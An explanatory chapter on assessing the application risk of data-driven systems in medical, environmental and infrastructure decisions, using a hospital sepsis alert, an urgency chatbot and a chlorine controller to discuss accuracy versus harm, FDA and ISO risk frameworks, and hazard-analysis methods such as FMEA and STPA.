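# Assessing the risk of data-driven systems in medical, environmental and infrastructure decisions

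## What application risk is and why accuracy does not measure it

Application risk is the risk of harm from using a system for a given decision in a given setting. The term matters most for systems that learn from data, which find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones instead of following rules written by experts. Doctors use such systems to read scans and identify patients who are getting worse, forecasters use them to predict floods, and engineers use them to help run power grids. Developers usually describe a system by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy depends on the model and the test cases, but application risk also depends on what people do with the output, who could be hurt, and how badly.

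### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

One example is a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis*, a review of 26 studies by Kwok, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide. The alert software reads vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's electronic record, computes a score and shows a warning when the score crosses a threshold. According to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), the warning should prompt staff to take blood cultures, follow the patient's lactate (a marker of severity), and start antibiotics and fluids quickly.

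Suppose a patient develops sepsis but the score stays below the threshold, so no alert appears. The output is wrong, but it has not yet harmed anyone. It causes harm only if the nurse on duty also misses the signs, the antibiotics come late, and the delay makes a difference to this particular patient. Staff have little time to catch the error. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 treatment guidelines, which recommend antibiotics ideally within an hour of recognition if sepsis is definite or probable, and within three hours if it is only possible and the patient is not in shock.

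It is hard to say how often a miss ends in injury. In the studies of children that Kwok and colleagues reviewed, 22.6 percent of those with missed sepsis received intravenous antibiotics within 90 minutes, against 55.1 percent of the others. Those with missed sepsis were also more likely to enter intensive care within a day (87.5 against 30.5 percent), but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The adult studies conflict. One found 25.5 percent mortality after late recognition and 10.3 percent after early recognition, while a large emergency-department study found lower mortality among patients whose sepsis had gone unrecognised (2.3 against 10.4 percent). That lower mortality is more likely to reflect staff overlooking milder cases than any benefit from missing sepsis.

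False alarms cause a different kind of harm. A doctor who believes one may give unnecessary strong antibiotics, which exposes the patient to side effects and, over many patients, breeds resistant bacteria. Doctors already make this mistake often. *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) cites a cohort of 2,579 patients with suspected sepsis in which only 43 percent of those who received antibiotics were likely to have had an infection. A doctor who has stopped believing the alerts may ignore a correct one along with the false ones. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes a health system whose staff left most of one model's alerts unacknowledged.

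### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use standard terms to describe risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts its terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international standards.

- **Harm** is injury or damage to people, property or the environment.
- A **hazard** is a condition or event that can lead to harm. The missing alert is one, and so is the staff's habit of clicking alerts away.
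- **Risk** combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so that the one word covers both a reactor meltdown and a car crash.
- **Tolerable risk** is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context.
- **Residual risk** is the risk that remains once all protective measures are in place.

Under these definitions, a system is safe when its residual risk is tolerable. No system is free of risk, and ISO/IEC prefers that standards avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives. For example, the term "protective helmet" implies a weaker guarantee than "safety helmet".

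Guide 51 also divides the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The third matters a lot for software that advises people. In an invented example, the sepsis alert monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, and the software misses 10 of them. Staff notice 7 of the 10 in time without help. Each of the other 3 has a one-in-ten chance of a lasting injury from the delay, which gives an expected 0.3 injuries per 1,000 patients. If staff come to rely on the alert and notice only 4 of the 10, the expected number of injuries doubles to 0.6, while the model's error rate stays the same.

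### What a low average hides

A developer trains a model on past cases with known answers, here patient records with a label for whether sepsis followed. The model contains adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, which determine how it turns a record into a prediction. A loss function scores each prediction by its distance from the right answer, with zero for a perfect match. The training procedure then changes the adjustable numbers step by step to bring down the average score. For m cases with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, it looks for the function h that makes

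(1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, an unlucky name, since it contains no injuries, only distances between predictions and labels. Nor does a low value promise much about new cases. As the National Academies point out, even a model with zero loss on its training data may err after release, and the mathematical guarantees that limit such errors rest on assumptions that practice violates.

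Accuracy is an average over cases, so a rare error barely lowers it, however serious the consequences. A model that handles 9,999 cases correctly and makes a fatal error on the ten-thousandth is 99.99 percent accurate, and fixing that error would raise its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Errors need not be rare for accuracy to mislead. Imagine two sepsis models, one quiet and one noisy, running on the same 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis:

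| | Quiet model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 10 | 45 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 45 |
| Total errors | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Half of each model's alerts are correct, so that figure does not distinguish them either. (A third model that never raised an alert would also reach 95 percent accuracy.) But the quiet model misses eight times as many septic patients. If a miss does twenty times the harm of a false alarm, the quiet model's errors do 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 units of harm and the noisy model's do 5 × 20 + 45 = 145. The factor of twenty is a guess, but the quiet model does more harm at any factor above one.

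A developer can, and often should, include such a factor in the loss function, but the average still doesn't show where the errors fall. Mirugwe gives the example of a diagnostic tool with 92 percent accuracy overall and 74 percent in one subgroup. If that subgroup makes up a tenth of the patients, accuracy for everyone else is 94 percent, and the subgroup's error rate is more than four times that of the other patients.

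Language models have reached the ceiling of older tests of medical knowledge, but their medical advice can still be harmful. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 real cases in which a general doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. A panel of 29 physicians helped build the test, and specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Exam questions that supply the options can hardly detect such omissions. No patient was involved in the study, and Wu and colleagues assessed what would follow if a doctor acted on the advice as written. By the same measure, doing nothing scored 37 percent, which was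 worse than any of the systems.

### Risk and uncertainty

Better weights and finer breakdowns still depend on the assumption that someone knows how often each kind of error will occur. Kush Varshney of IBM questioned that assumption in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney 2016) and developed the argument later that year with Homa Alemzadeh in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh 2016). The second paper adopts the risk theorist Niklas Möller's definition of safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Risk here means expected harm under known probabilities. A casino faces risk because it knows the odds of the roulette wheel. Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing the odds, when more knowledge could in principle reveal them. A hospital that installs a sepsis model trained on another hospital's patients faces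 epistemic uncertainty until it checks how often the model errs on its own patients.

Minimising average loss addresses only the first part, and Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why it does not address the second. The training cases may come from a different population than the cases in use, and nobody may be able to say how different. Even with the right population, some combinations of features are so rare that the training data contain none of them, so predictions for them reflect the method's built-in assumptions. Expected loss also describes the long run, while a clinic may use a model on a few dozen people. If each of 50 patients has a 1 percent chance of a grave error, the expected number of errors is 0.5, but about 9 clinics in 100 will see two or more, at least four times the expected number.

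An assessor needs to know whether a safety claim rests on a count or a judgement. The error rate at the old hospital comes from counting errors. A careful person can always put a number on the error rate at the new hospital too, but that number would be a judgement. Some decision theorists hold that all uncertainty is ultimately probability, but this distinction still matters in practice, whether or not it holds in theory.

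Varshney and Alemzadeh used this argument to divide applications into two types. In Type A applications, such as medical robots, autonomous cars, power grids, loan approval and parole, errors can do serious harm within a short time and there are many uncertainties, so minimising average loss is not enough. In Type B applications, such as placing advertisements, recommending films and filtering spam, errors do little harm and developers can train and test on billions of cases, so minimising average loss is sufficient. They saw no reason in advance why severity and uncertainty should go together, but found that they usually did.

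The division is useful only as a first sorting. Type A includes loan approval, although a refused loan injures nobody in the sense of Guide 51. Type B includes harms that are merely slow. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider a person who sees advertisements for worse-paid jobs and ends up with a poorer life, and they decline to call this a safety issue because the consequence is delayed and hypothetical. Severe harm to a few users among a billion would also disappear in the kind of average that Type B testing relies on. The final version of their paper, from 2017, drops the two labels but keeps the reasoning, with a threshold of severity above which uncertainty must be considered. With or without the labels, the classification depends on how a system is used, since the same language model can write an advertisement or advise a doctor.

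### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who chaired the National Academies committee, said that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97 percent performance, while builders of safety-critical systems want error rates of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). An error rate of 3 percent is 30 million times higher than that. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the same committee, attributed the difference to habits of measurement, with machine-learning researchers mostly studying the average case and builders of safety-critical systems worrying about the worst.

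The comparison is a little unfair because the 97 percent is the share of photographs that the best program labelled correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while the one in a billion is a target for a whole system with its backups. A car that misreads one camera image can still avoid a pedestrian if its radar detects them. The National Academies also conclude that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though their learned components do not.

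One error in a billion is also not a universal standard. In most of the cohorts that Kwok and colleagues reviewed, doctors misdiagnosed sepsis in 8.3 to 25.3 percent of patients, and a hospital that required a sepsis alert to meet that standard would never have one. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that society tolerates far more deaths on the roads than in commercial aircraft. The National Academies add that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between military and commercial service, and that the Wright brothers accepted dangers no airline passenger would. An error rate therefore means little unless we know what the system is used for, who is exposed to the risk and what the alternative is.

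An assessment of application risk takes these matters in order:

1. Rank the stakes of the intended use, and settle how much assessment it needs.
2. Find the hazards, including those that arise from the way people use the output.
3. Measure the errors and convert them into expected harm.
4. Put an upper limit on failures too rare to appear in the tests.
5. Ask what could make that limit fail in use.
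6. Test the system in the place of use, with the people who will work with it.
7. Decide whether the residual risk is tolerable.
8. After release, monitor the system, report incidents, and withdraw it if necessary.

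## Deciding how much assessment a use needs

An assessment begins with the intended use, a written statement of what the system is for, who uses it, on whom or what, and under which conditions. For the sepsis alert, it might read: "The software warns nurses and doctors on adult general wards that a patient may be developing sepsis. It recalculates a score every 15 minutes from vital signs and laboratory results. Staff examine the patient before starting treatment. The software is not for children and not for ruling sepsis out." The last exclusion is easy to overlook, but a doctor who takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well is using the software outside its intended use.

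An assessor ranks the use rather than the model, because a small change to the stated use can greatly change the stakes. If the software orders the antibiotics itself, nobody examines the patient between a false alarm and the first dose. If it only selects old records for a yearly audit, a missed case doesn't delay anyone's treatment.

Generative models, which produce open-ended text or other content, make the statement harder to keep to because users can type anything. Developers of older medical software tested it on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. According to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concedes that generative devices may have too large a range of inputs and outputs to test this way.

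A developer can narrow the range by design. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In this product, a language model holds the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines what happens. It is debatable whether this makes it a generative device, since the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had yet to authorise one.

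### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026 the FDA put forward a way of ranking such uses in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA says the paper does not change policy or set expectations about evidence, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

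One axis describes the activity that the software performs. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists its four positions:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
2. Information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
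3. Action under the supervision of a health professional.
4. Fully autonomous action.

Actions here include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, although both are only information. Among actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even with the same degree of supervision.

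Risk rises along both axes, but this doesn't tell us which of two uses is riskier if each is higher on a different axis. Software that prescribes for strep throat on its own is further along the activity axis than software that advises a diabetic on insulin doses, but the insulin advice can do more damage. The rule doesn't determine which needs the longer assessment.

The FDA considers an output more directive the more specific and personal it is, even if it avoids words such as "should" or "recommend". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that, in the FDA's view, a line such as "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. A developer therefore cannot count on a disclaimer to lower the rank.

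The FDA is also considering a higher place on the consequence axis for functions whose errors users cannot detect, such as laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing. Functions for patients are included because patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The concern is reasonable, but the consequence axis is an odd place for it, because a user's ability to detect an error affects the chance that it gets through, not the severity of the injury. A wrong insulin dose causes the same injury whether the patient or the doctor failed to spot it.

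The activity axis addresses that chance more closely. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. As software acts more independently, oversight shrinks and an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm. The comparison holds only for systems that err equally often. Suppose an autonomous system errs once in 10,000 uses and nobody checks it, while an advisory system errs once in 100 and its users catch nine errors out of ten. The advisory system lets through one error in 1,000 uses, ten times as many as the autonomous one, yet it ranks lower on the activity axis. A system's rank determines how closely it is assessed and is set before anyone has measured its errors, so a low rank is not evidence of low risk.

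### Three systems, several rankings

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, ranks medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's information plays in care. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by type of use. Medical and infrastructure uses can both fall into its high-risk class, which carries legal duties. An assessor should check current law for the date those duties begin.

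The table classifies three systems under these schemes: the sepsis alert, a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care, and a controller that doses chlorine in a town's drinking water without waiting for an operator's approval.

| | Sepsis alert | Urgency chatbot | Chlorine controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: activity | Directs action | Informs at first, may come to direct action | Acts autonomously |
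| FDA: consequence | Severe | Limited to severe, depending on the complaint | Severe |
| IMDRF: condition | Life-threatening | Unknown until the user describes it | No patient |
| IMDRF: role of information | Prompts treatment | Steers the decision to seek care | None, since the system acts |
| EU AI Act | Medical use | Medical use | Infrastructure use |

The FDA's paper directly covers only the chatbot. The sepsis alert computes a score and generates no text, and the controller is not a medical device, so the table applies the paper's axes to those two only by analogy.

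The schemes agree most closely on the sepsis alert, which concerns a deadly condition and prompts treatment within hours. If a hospital displayed only the score, without a warning, the alert would rank lower on the activity axis, but sepsis would be just as dangerous. Under US law, the first question is whether the alert is a device at all. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. To be excluded, according to the National Law Review, software must support a health professional and must not analyse a medical image or a "pattern or signal", among other conditions. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, according to the same publication, so an alert that follows vital signs through the night is probably a device. The chatbot does not meet the condition about supporting a health professional, because it advises patients.

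The chatbot is hard to rate because nobody knows the user's condition in advance. One user may have a rash and the next a heart attack, so a scheme that starts from the seriousness of the condition gives the same software two different ratings. The cautious approach is to rate it by the most serious complaint that users will plausibly bring. The chatbot's position on the activity axis can also change during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a tool that starts with general information and becomes more directive as the exchange goes on. The FDA is therefore considering whether to judge risk over whole, realistic conversations. Sending every user to hospital would not make the chatbot safe, because the FDA also counts unnecessary care, anxiety and lost trust as harm.

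Schemes built around a patient fit the chlorine controller poorly. Too little chlorine leaves dangerous microbes alive, and too much can injure the people who drink the water. Most of them had no medical condition beforehand, so the IMDRF's first factor does not apply. The FDA's axes apply more easily outside medicine, because software in any field can act alone and do severe harm. But severity does not measure how many people are harmed. A wrong insulin dose and a wrong chlorine dose may both count as severe, although the first endangers one person and the second perhaps 50,000. The AI Act covers infrastructure, but its single high-risk class does not separate these cases either. For any system that serves many people at once, an assessor should separately record how many people a single failure can affect.

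### Objections to the grid

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), puts the total at more than 500 and describes competing views. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, submitted a detailed comment. It supports the two axes as a concept but objects that the line between non-directive and action-directing information is not obvious. The Chamber accepts that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but wants the FDA to state what does, with worked examples from different fields of medicine, so that companies place similar products the same way.

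The FDA's idea of a continuum is a partial answer. It makes an exact line unnecessary for describing a product, but it does not help a company that must know whether to run a trial. The Chamber also fears sharp steps between the cells of the grid, where a slight difference in description brings a much heavier burden and manufacturers design around the boundary. Its two requests conflict, because objective criteria for placing products in the grid would create the kind of boundary that manufacturers can design around. Increasing the required evidence gradually, as the Chamber proposes, would reduce the incentive to do this.

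A second complaint is that the grid does not state what evidence each cell requires. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert from the first week of the comment period, points out that the FDA describes several testing methods but does not match them to regions of the grid. In fairness, the FDA said from the start that it was not announcing evidence requirements. It broadly suggests that evidence should increase with risk and that some devices might not need a prospective clinical study. But a developer and a reviewer can agree on a cell and still disagree over whether 200 test cases are enough or 20,000 are needed. Industrial engineers avoid this particular dispute by using safety integrity levels, each of which has a numerical limit on failures.

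Lenz places the gap earlier in the process, when developers set the requirements for a product's design. Developers should derive their pass marks from these requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write them for a device with variable outputs. Test cases cannot show that the chatbot gives enough good answers until someone has defined what a good answer is.

The critics differ on how the grid should relate to the existing device classes. US law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and Covington finds it unclear how the grid relates to them. The Chamber wants to keep the two separate, arguing that statute already determines a device's class and its route to market, and that the grid should inform risk management without becoming a de facto classification system. Its members would benefit from this separation, since a high place on the grid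 would not automatically bring a heavier procedure. The argument still has merit while nobody has defined the grid's cells, because an automatic link would give a vague judgement legal consequences.

The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication, and asks the FDA to consider how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. This is a better test than the type of user. It still leads to the FDA's conclusion about the urgency chatbot, because no professional reviews the advice before the patient decides to stay at home.

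Regulators may be slow to provide answers. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Until regulators provide answers, developers and hospitals will have to set their own requirements for each rank and defend them.

### Advice that works as a decision

Assessors can easily rank a system too low if they rely on the developer's description of it. When a tool is described as advisory, they may assess it lightly because they assume that a person will check each output. But staff on a busy ward may simply follow its recommendations, so that the tool works as if it were autonomous even though its stated use is still advisory.

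Another FDA scheme, for AI in decisions about drugs, deals with this more directly by combining the consequence of a decision with the model's influence on it. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes the FDA's example of a model that sorts participants by their risk of a dangerous side effect. Those at low risk go home and those at high risk stay in hospital. The FDA rates the model's influence as high because the model alone determines where each person goes. The same reasoning applies to a tool whose recommendations a doctor formally approves but never changes.

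Hospitals can measure a tool's influence by the share of its wrong recommendations that staff follow, which requires someone to establish independently which recommendations were wrong. The overall rate of agreement is easier to find but misleading, because it can be the same whether or not staff catch the errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and staff reject 30. If they reject exactly the wrong ones, no error gets through, but if they reject 30 at random, they will catch about one error, miss about 29 and turn down about 29 correct recommendations. Staff agree with the tool 97 percent of the time in both cases.

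Before release, there is usually no figure for how often users catch an advisory tool's errors. The cautious default is to rank the tool as if it made the decisions itself, and to lower the rank only with evidence that users catch its errors under working conditions. This requires more testing for tools that people do check carefully, but ranking a tool too low exposes patients to a system that nobody has examined closely.

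The default also affects who should do the ranking. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health-care providers are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is plausible for the model's errors, but a developer has much less control over staffing on a night shift, or over a manager who tells nurses to follow every alert. A hospital that changes its staffing or its instructions to nurses in these ways has altered the use and needs to rank it again.

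## Finding the ways a system can cause harm

Once assessors have ranked a use, they look for what could go wrong in it, which engineers call hazard analysis. They first write down the operating conditions, since a sepsis alert that fails to go off is more dangerous on a general ward at night than in intensive care, where nurses watch each patient closely. They then list the hazards, trace the causes and consequences of each, and estimate how severe and how probable the harm would be. If the risk is too high, they add a control, which is any change to the design or working routine that lowers the risk, and then repeat the estimate.

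Suppose the sepsis alert relies on lactate, which the ward rarely measures at night, and the software assumes a normal value when the result is missing. A patient whose lactate is rising can then keep a low score and receive antibiotics hours late. The patient could die, so the severity is high. To estimate the probability, the analysts check old records and find that 40 percent of night-time scores used an assumed value. They still have to find out how many of those patients had sepsis. As a control, the developer adds a message saying that the score is incomplete and the nurse should order the test.

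The analysts reassess because a control can also cause harm. Nurses who see the new message 20 times a night may start to dismiss both it and real alerts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies hazard analysis to products with learned components, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers.

### The chain in ISO 14971

Manufacturers of medical devices organise this work under ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition defines a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard (ISO, 2019). A foreseeable sequence of events leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation, and harm may follow. In the lactate example, the hazard is a wrongly low score. No alert appears, the nurse takes the silence as a good sign, and nobody calls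 a doctor. The hazardous situation is a septic patient without treatment, and the harm is the resulting organ damage. Laying out the sequence shows where someone could interrupt it. The developer can correct the score, and the hospital can require bedside checks at fixed times whether or not an alert appears.

Companies disagree about whether a wrong score is a hazard. Wrong information cannot injure anyone directly, so many companies reserve the word for the last link before the hazardous situation, according to *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide from the consultancy Johner Institute. Others apply it to any outward behaviour of the device that contributes to harm, which would include the score. Either usage fits the standard, but a team has to choose one, or its list will mix software bugs with burns and the entries won't be comparable.

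In June 2026 ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion document that explains how to apply each clause of ISO 14971 to machine learning without adding steps or requirements. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review from a testing and certification body, identifies a 15-row table as the part with the most practical value. Each row links a hazard to the harm it could cause and to possible controls. The topics include poor data, bias, users who trust the device too much, and overfitting, where a model matches its training cases so closely that it does badly on new ones. The document also lists questions for finding hazards and includes a six-level scale of autonomy. ISO's final draft recommends that the team include people who know the clinical workflow, alongside specialists in machine learning, computing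 and usability.

NSF also points out that the document names hazards without explaining how to measure them. For example, it lists sample size as a concern but gives no guidance on choosing one. It also assumes a limited range of outputs and a right answer to compare them with. This suits the sepsis alert, but the document excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it does not cover the urgency chatbot. The chatbot's developer can still follow ISO 14971 but has no matching set of examples. It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to hybrids, such as a language model that is restricted to answering "urgent" or "not urgent" and so behaves like an ordinary classifier. NSF expects manufacturers of such hybrids to decide this themselves and justify their decision.

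### Two methods applied to the sepsis alert

Analysts can search for hazards in several ways, and where they start affects what they find. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they divide a system into parts, ask how each part could fail, and work out how that failure would affect the whole system. Hospital teams often apply the method to a process of care, where the parts are steps such as taking blood or recording a dose.

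System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control. As Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe it, accidents can also come from interactions between parts that all work as specified. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. For every control action, they ask whether a hazard would arise if someone:

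- failed to take it
- took it when it was unsafe
- took it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped it too soon or continued it too long

Finally they look for reasons why each unsafe action could occur.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how an analysis that starts by looking only for broken parts can miss a hazard, because none of the lander's parts had broken. The software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The engineers expected that signal, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the crash to the controller's process model, its stored picture of the thing it controls, which recorded the lander as already on the ground.

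The table applies both methods to the sepsis alert, with invented examples.

| | FMEA: a part or step that fails | STPA: an unsafe action and a reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed case | The model gives a septic patient a score below the threshold | The nurse skips an examination because the silent screen looks like an all-clear |
| Late alert | A server fault delays the calculation | The alert comes too late because the score waits for a blood test that takes two hours, as planned |
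| Alert ignored after many false ones | The nurse fails to respond | The nurse dismisses a correct alert because most earlier ones were false |
| Missing laboratory data | The link to the laboratory breaks | The software scores the patient as well because nobody ordered the test |
| Unnecessary antibiotics | The model gives a patient without sepsis a high score | The doctor treats before examining the patient in order to meet a one-hour target |

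The ignored alert best shows the difference between FMEA and STPA. The model may produce only as many false alarms as its specification allows, and the screen may display every alert on time. An FMEA team can still record that the nurse failed to respond, but that wording suggests retraining the nurse. An STPA team would ask why ignoring the alert seemed reasonable, which leads to the threshold, the number of alerts per shift and the choice of who receives them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* reports that the literature is inconsistent about who gets the alert and what should trigger escalation, so the team will have to study its own hospital to answer.

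Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and their handbook gives no figures for the claim. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* is more cautious, saying that the two methods focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that STPA also depends heavily on the analyst's expertise.

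An STPA team can also draw its boundaries too narrowly. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) analysed a doctor's use of a diagnostic model with built-in explanations. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to a loss, including one in which the explanation is technically correct but the doctor misreads it. They deliberately left out poor data and faults in the algorithm, which an FMEA team would probably examine first. It makes sense to apply both methods when the stakes are high.

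### Scores that rank hazards

FMEA teams usually rank failures by a risk priority number, which is the product of scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, each typically from 1 to 10. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call this multiplication mathematically flawed because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

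Failures with the same product can therefore differ in important ways. A failure with severity 3, probability 8 and detection 8 scores 192, and so does one with severity 8, probability 3 and detection 8. The first may be a frequent nuisance and the second a rare cause of serious injury. If the team raises each severity by one point, the nuisance rises to 256 and the serious failure to 216. Multiplying a measured probability by a number of injuries avoids this problem, because both are real quantities. Without such measurements, a team does better to keep severity and probability as separate ratings and examine every severe hazard, however rare it seems.

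### Khlaaf's case for an operating domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, the engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers have borrowed FMEA from hardware engineering without its assumptions. Hardware engineers can measure how often a type of valve or relay breaks, because such parts fail at random through wear or damage. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same fault until someone changes the design. A learned model is even harder to analyse, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

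One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent people with darker skin. Its errors repeatedly affect that group, and a spare copy of the model would not help because it would make the same mistakes.

Failure rates are still meaningful under this argument, but a model's rate depends on its patients as well as on the model. If 5 percent of a clinic's patients belong to a group on which the model always fails, the model fails on 5 percent of patients. At a clinic where the group makes up 30 percent, the same model fails six times as often. A relay's failure rate, by contrast, can still apply when the relay is used elsewhere, as long as the conditions are similar. Khlaaf keeps FMEA as part of a wider assessment, where it can deal with defects in components. It would suit the laboratory link in the sepsis system.

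Khlaaf takes her remedy from automated driving, where engineers write an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. She also compares AI with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not a generic vehicle for all purposes. She thinks the risk of a general-purpose model without a defined domain is intractable to assess because the model has so many possible applications. She therefore wants a separate assessment for each use.

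Her domain includes the intended application, the people involved (including those who label the data), the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that might suffer most, and assets such as data and equipment. Assessors go through combinations of these elements, record the hazards, and give each hazard an index of severity and frequency. They then add controls and recalculate the index.

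The procedure is orderly, but nobody could carry it out in full, because a single application gives more than 30,000 combinations by a rough count of Khlaaf's categories. A team must therefore choose which combinations to examine, and it can miss a hazard when it chooses. The method can help a team find hazards, but the report does not cover how to estimate their likelihood, which Khlaaf calls an open problem for AI. The team needs other evidence for that half of the index.

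A system can still be hazardous within its defined domain. Khlaaf criticises developers who treat a system as safe once it does what they intended, because the intended behaviour can cause harm. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for a related problem. According to the National Academies, it covers foreseeable misuse and systems that operate as intended but meet situations they cannot handle.

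### Why a generative model's domain is hard to define

Ordinary software can enforce much of the sepsis alert's domain. It can check that the patient is an adult, the bed is on a general ward and the vital signs are recent, and withhold the score if any check fails. The urgency chatbot has no such simple checks. Its developer may exclude emergencies, but to enforce that exclusion, the software has to recognise a possible heart attack from a message like "my arm feels heavy and I'm sweating", which is the task the chatbot might get wrong. A second model could check the messages, but it might misread the same ones.

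Outputs raise a similar difficulty. The alert either appears or doesn't, so analysts can trace the consequences of a false alarm and a miss. But a chatbot's reply can give the right level of urgency with the wrong dose, or fail to ask a crucial question. Its harm also depends on what the user said earlier and already believes. Analysts can't list every harmful reply, so they group replies by what a user might do next, such as stay at home with a dangerous condition or stop taking a medicine. This makes the work manageable, but analysts may miss a harmful reply that fits none of the groups.

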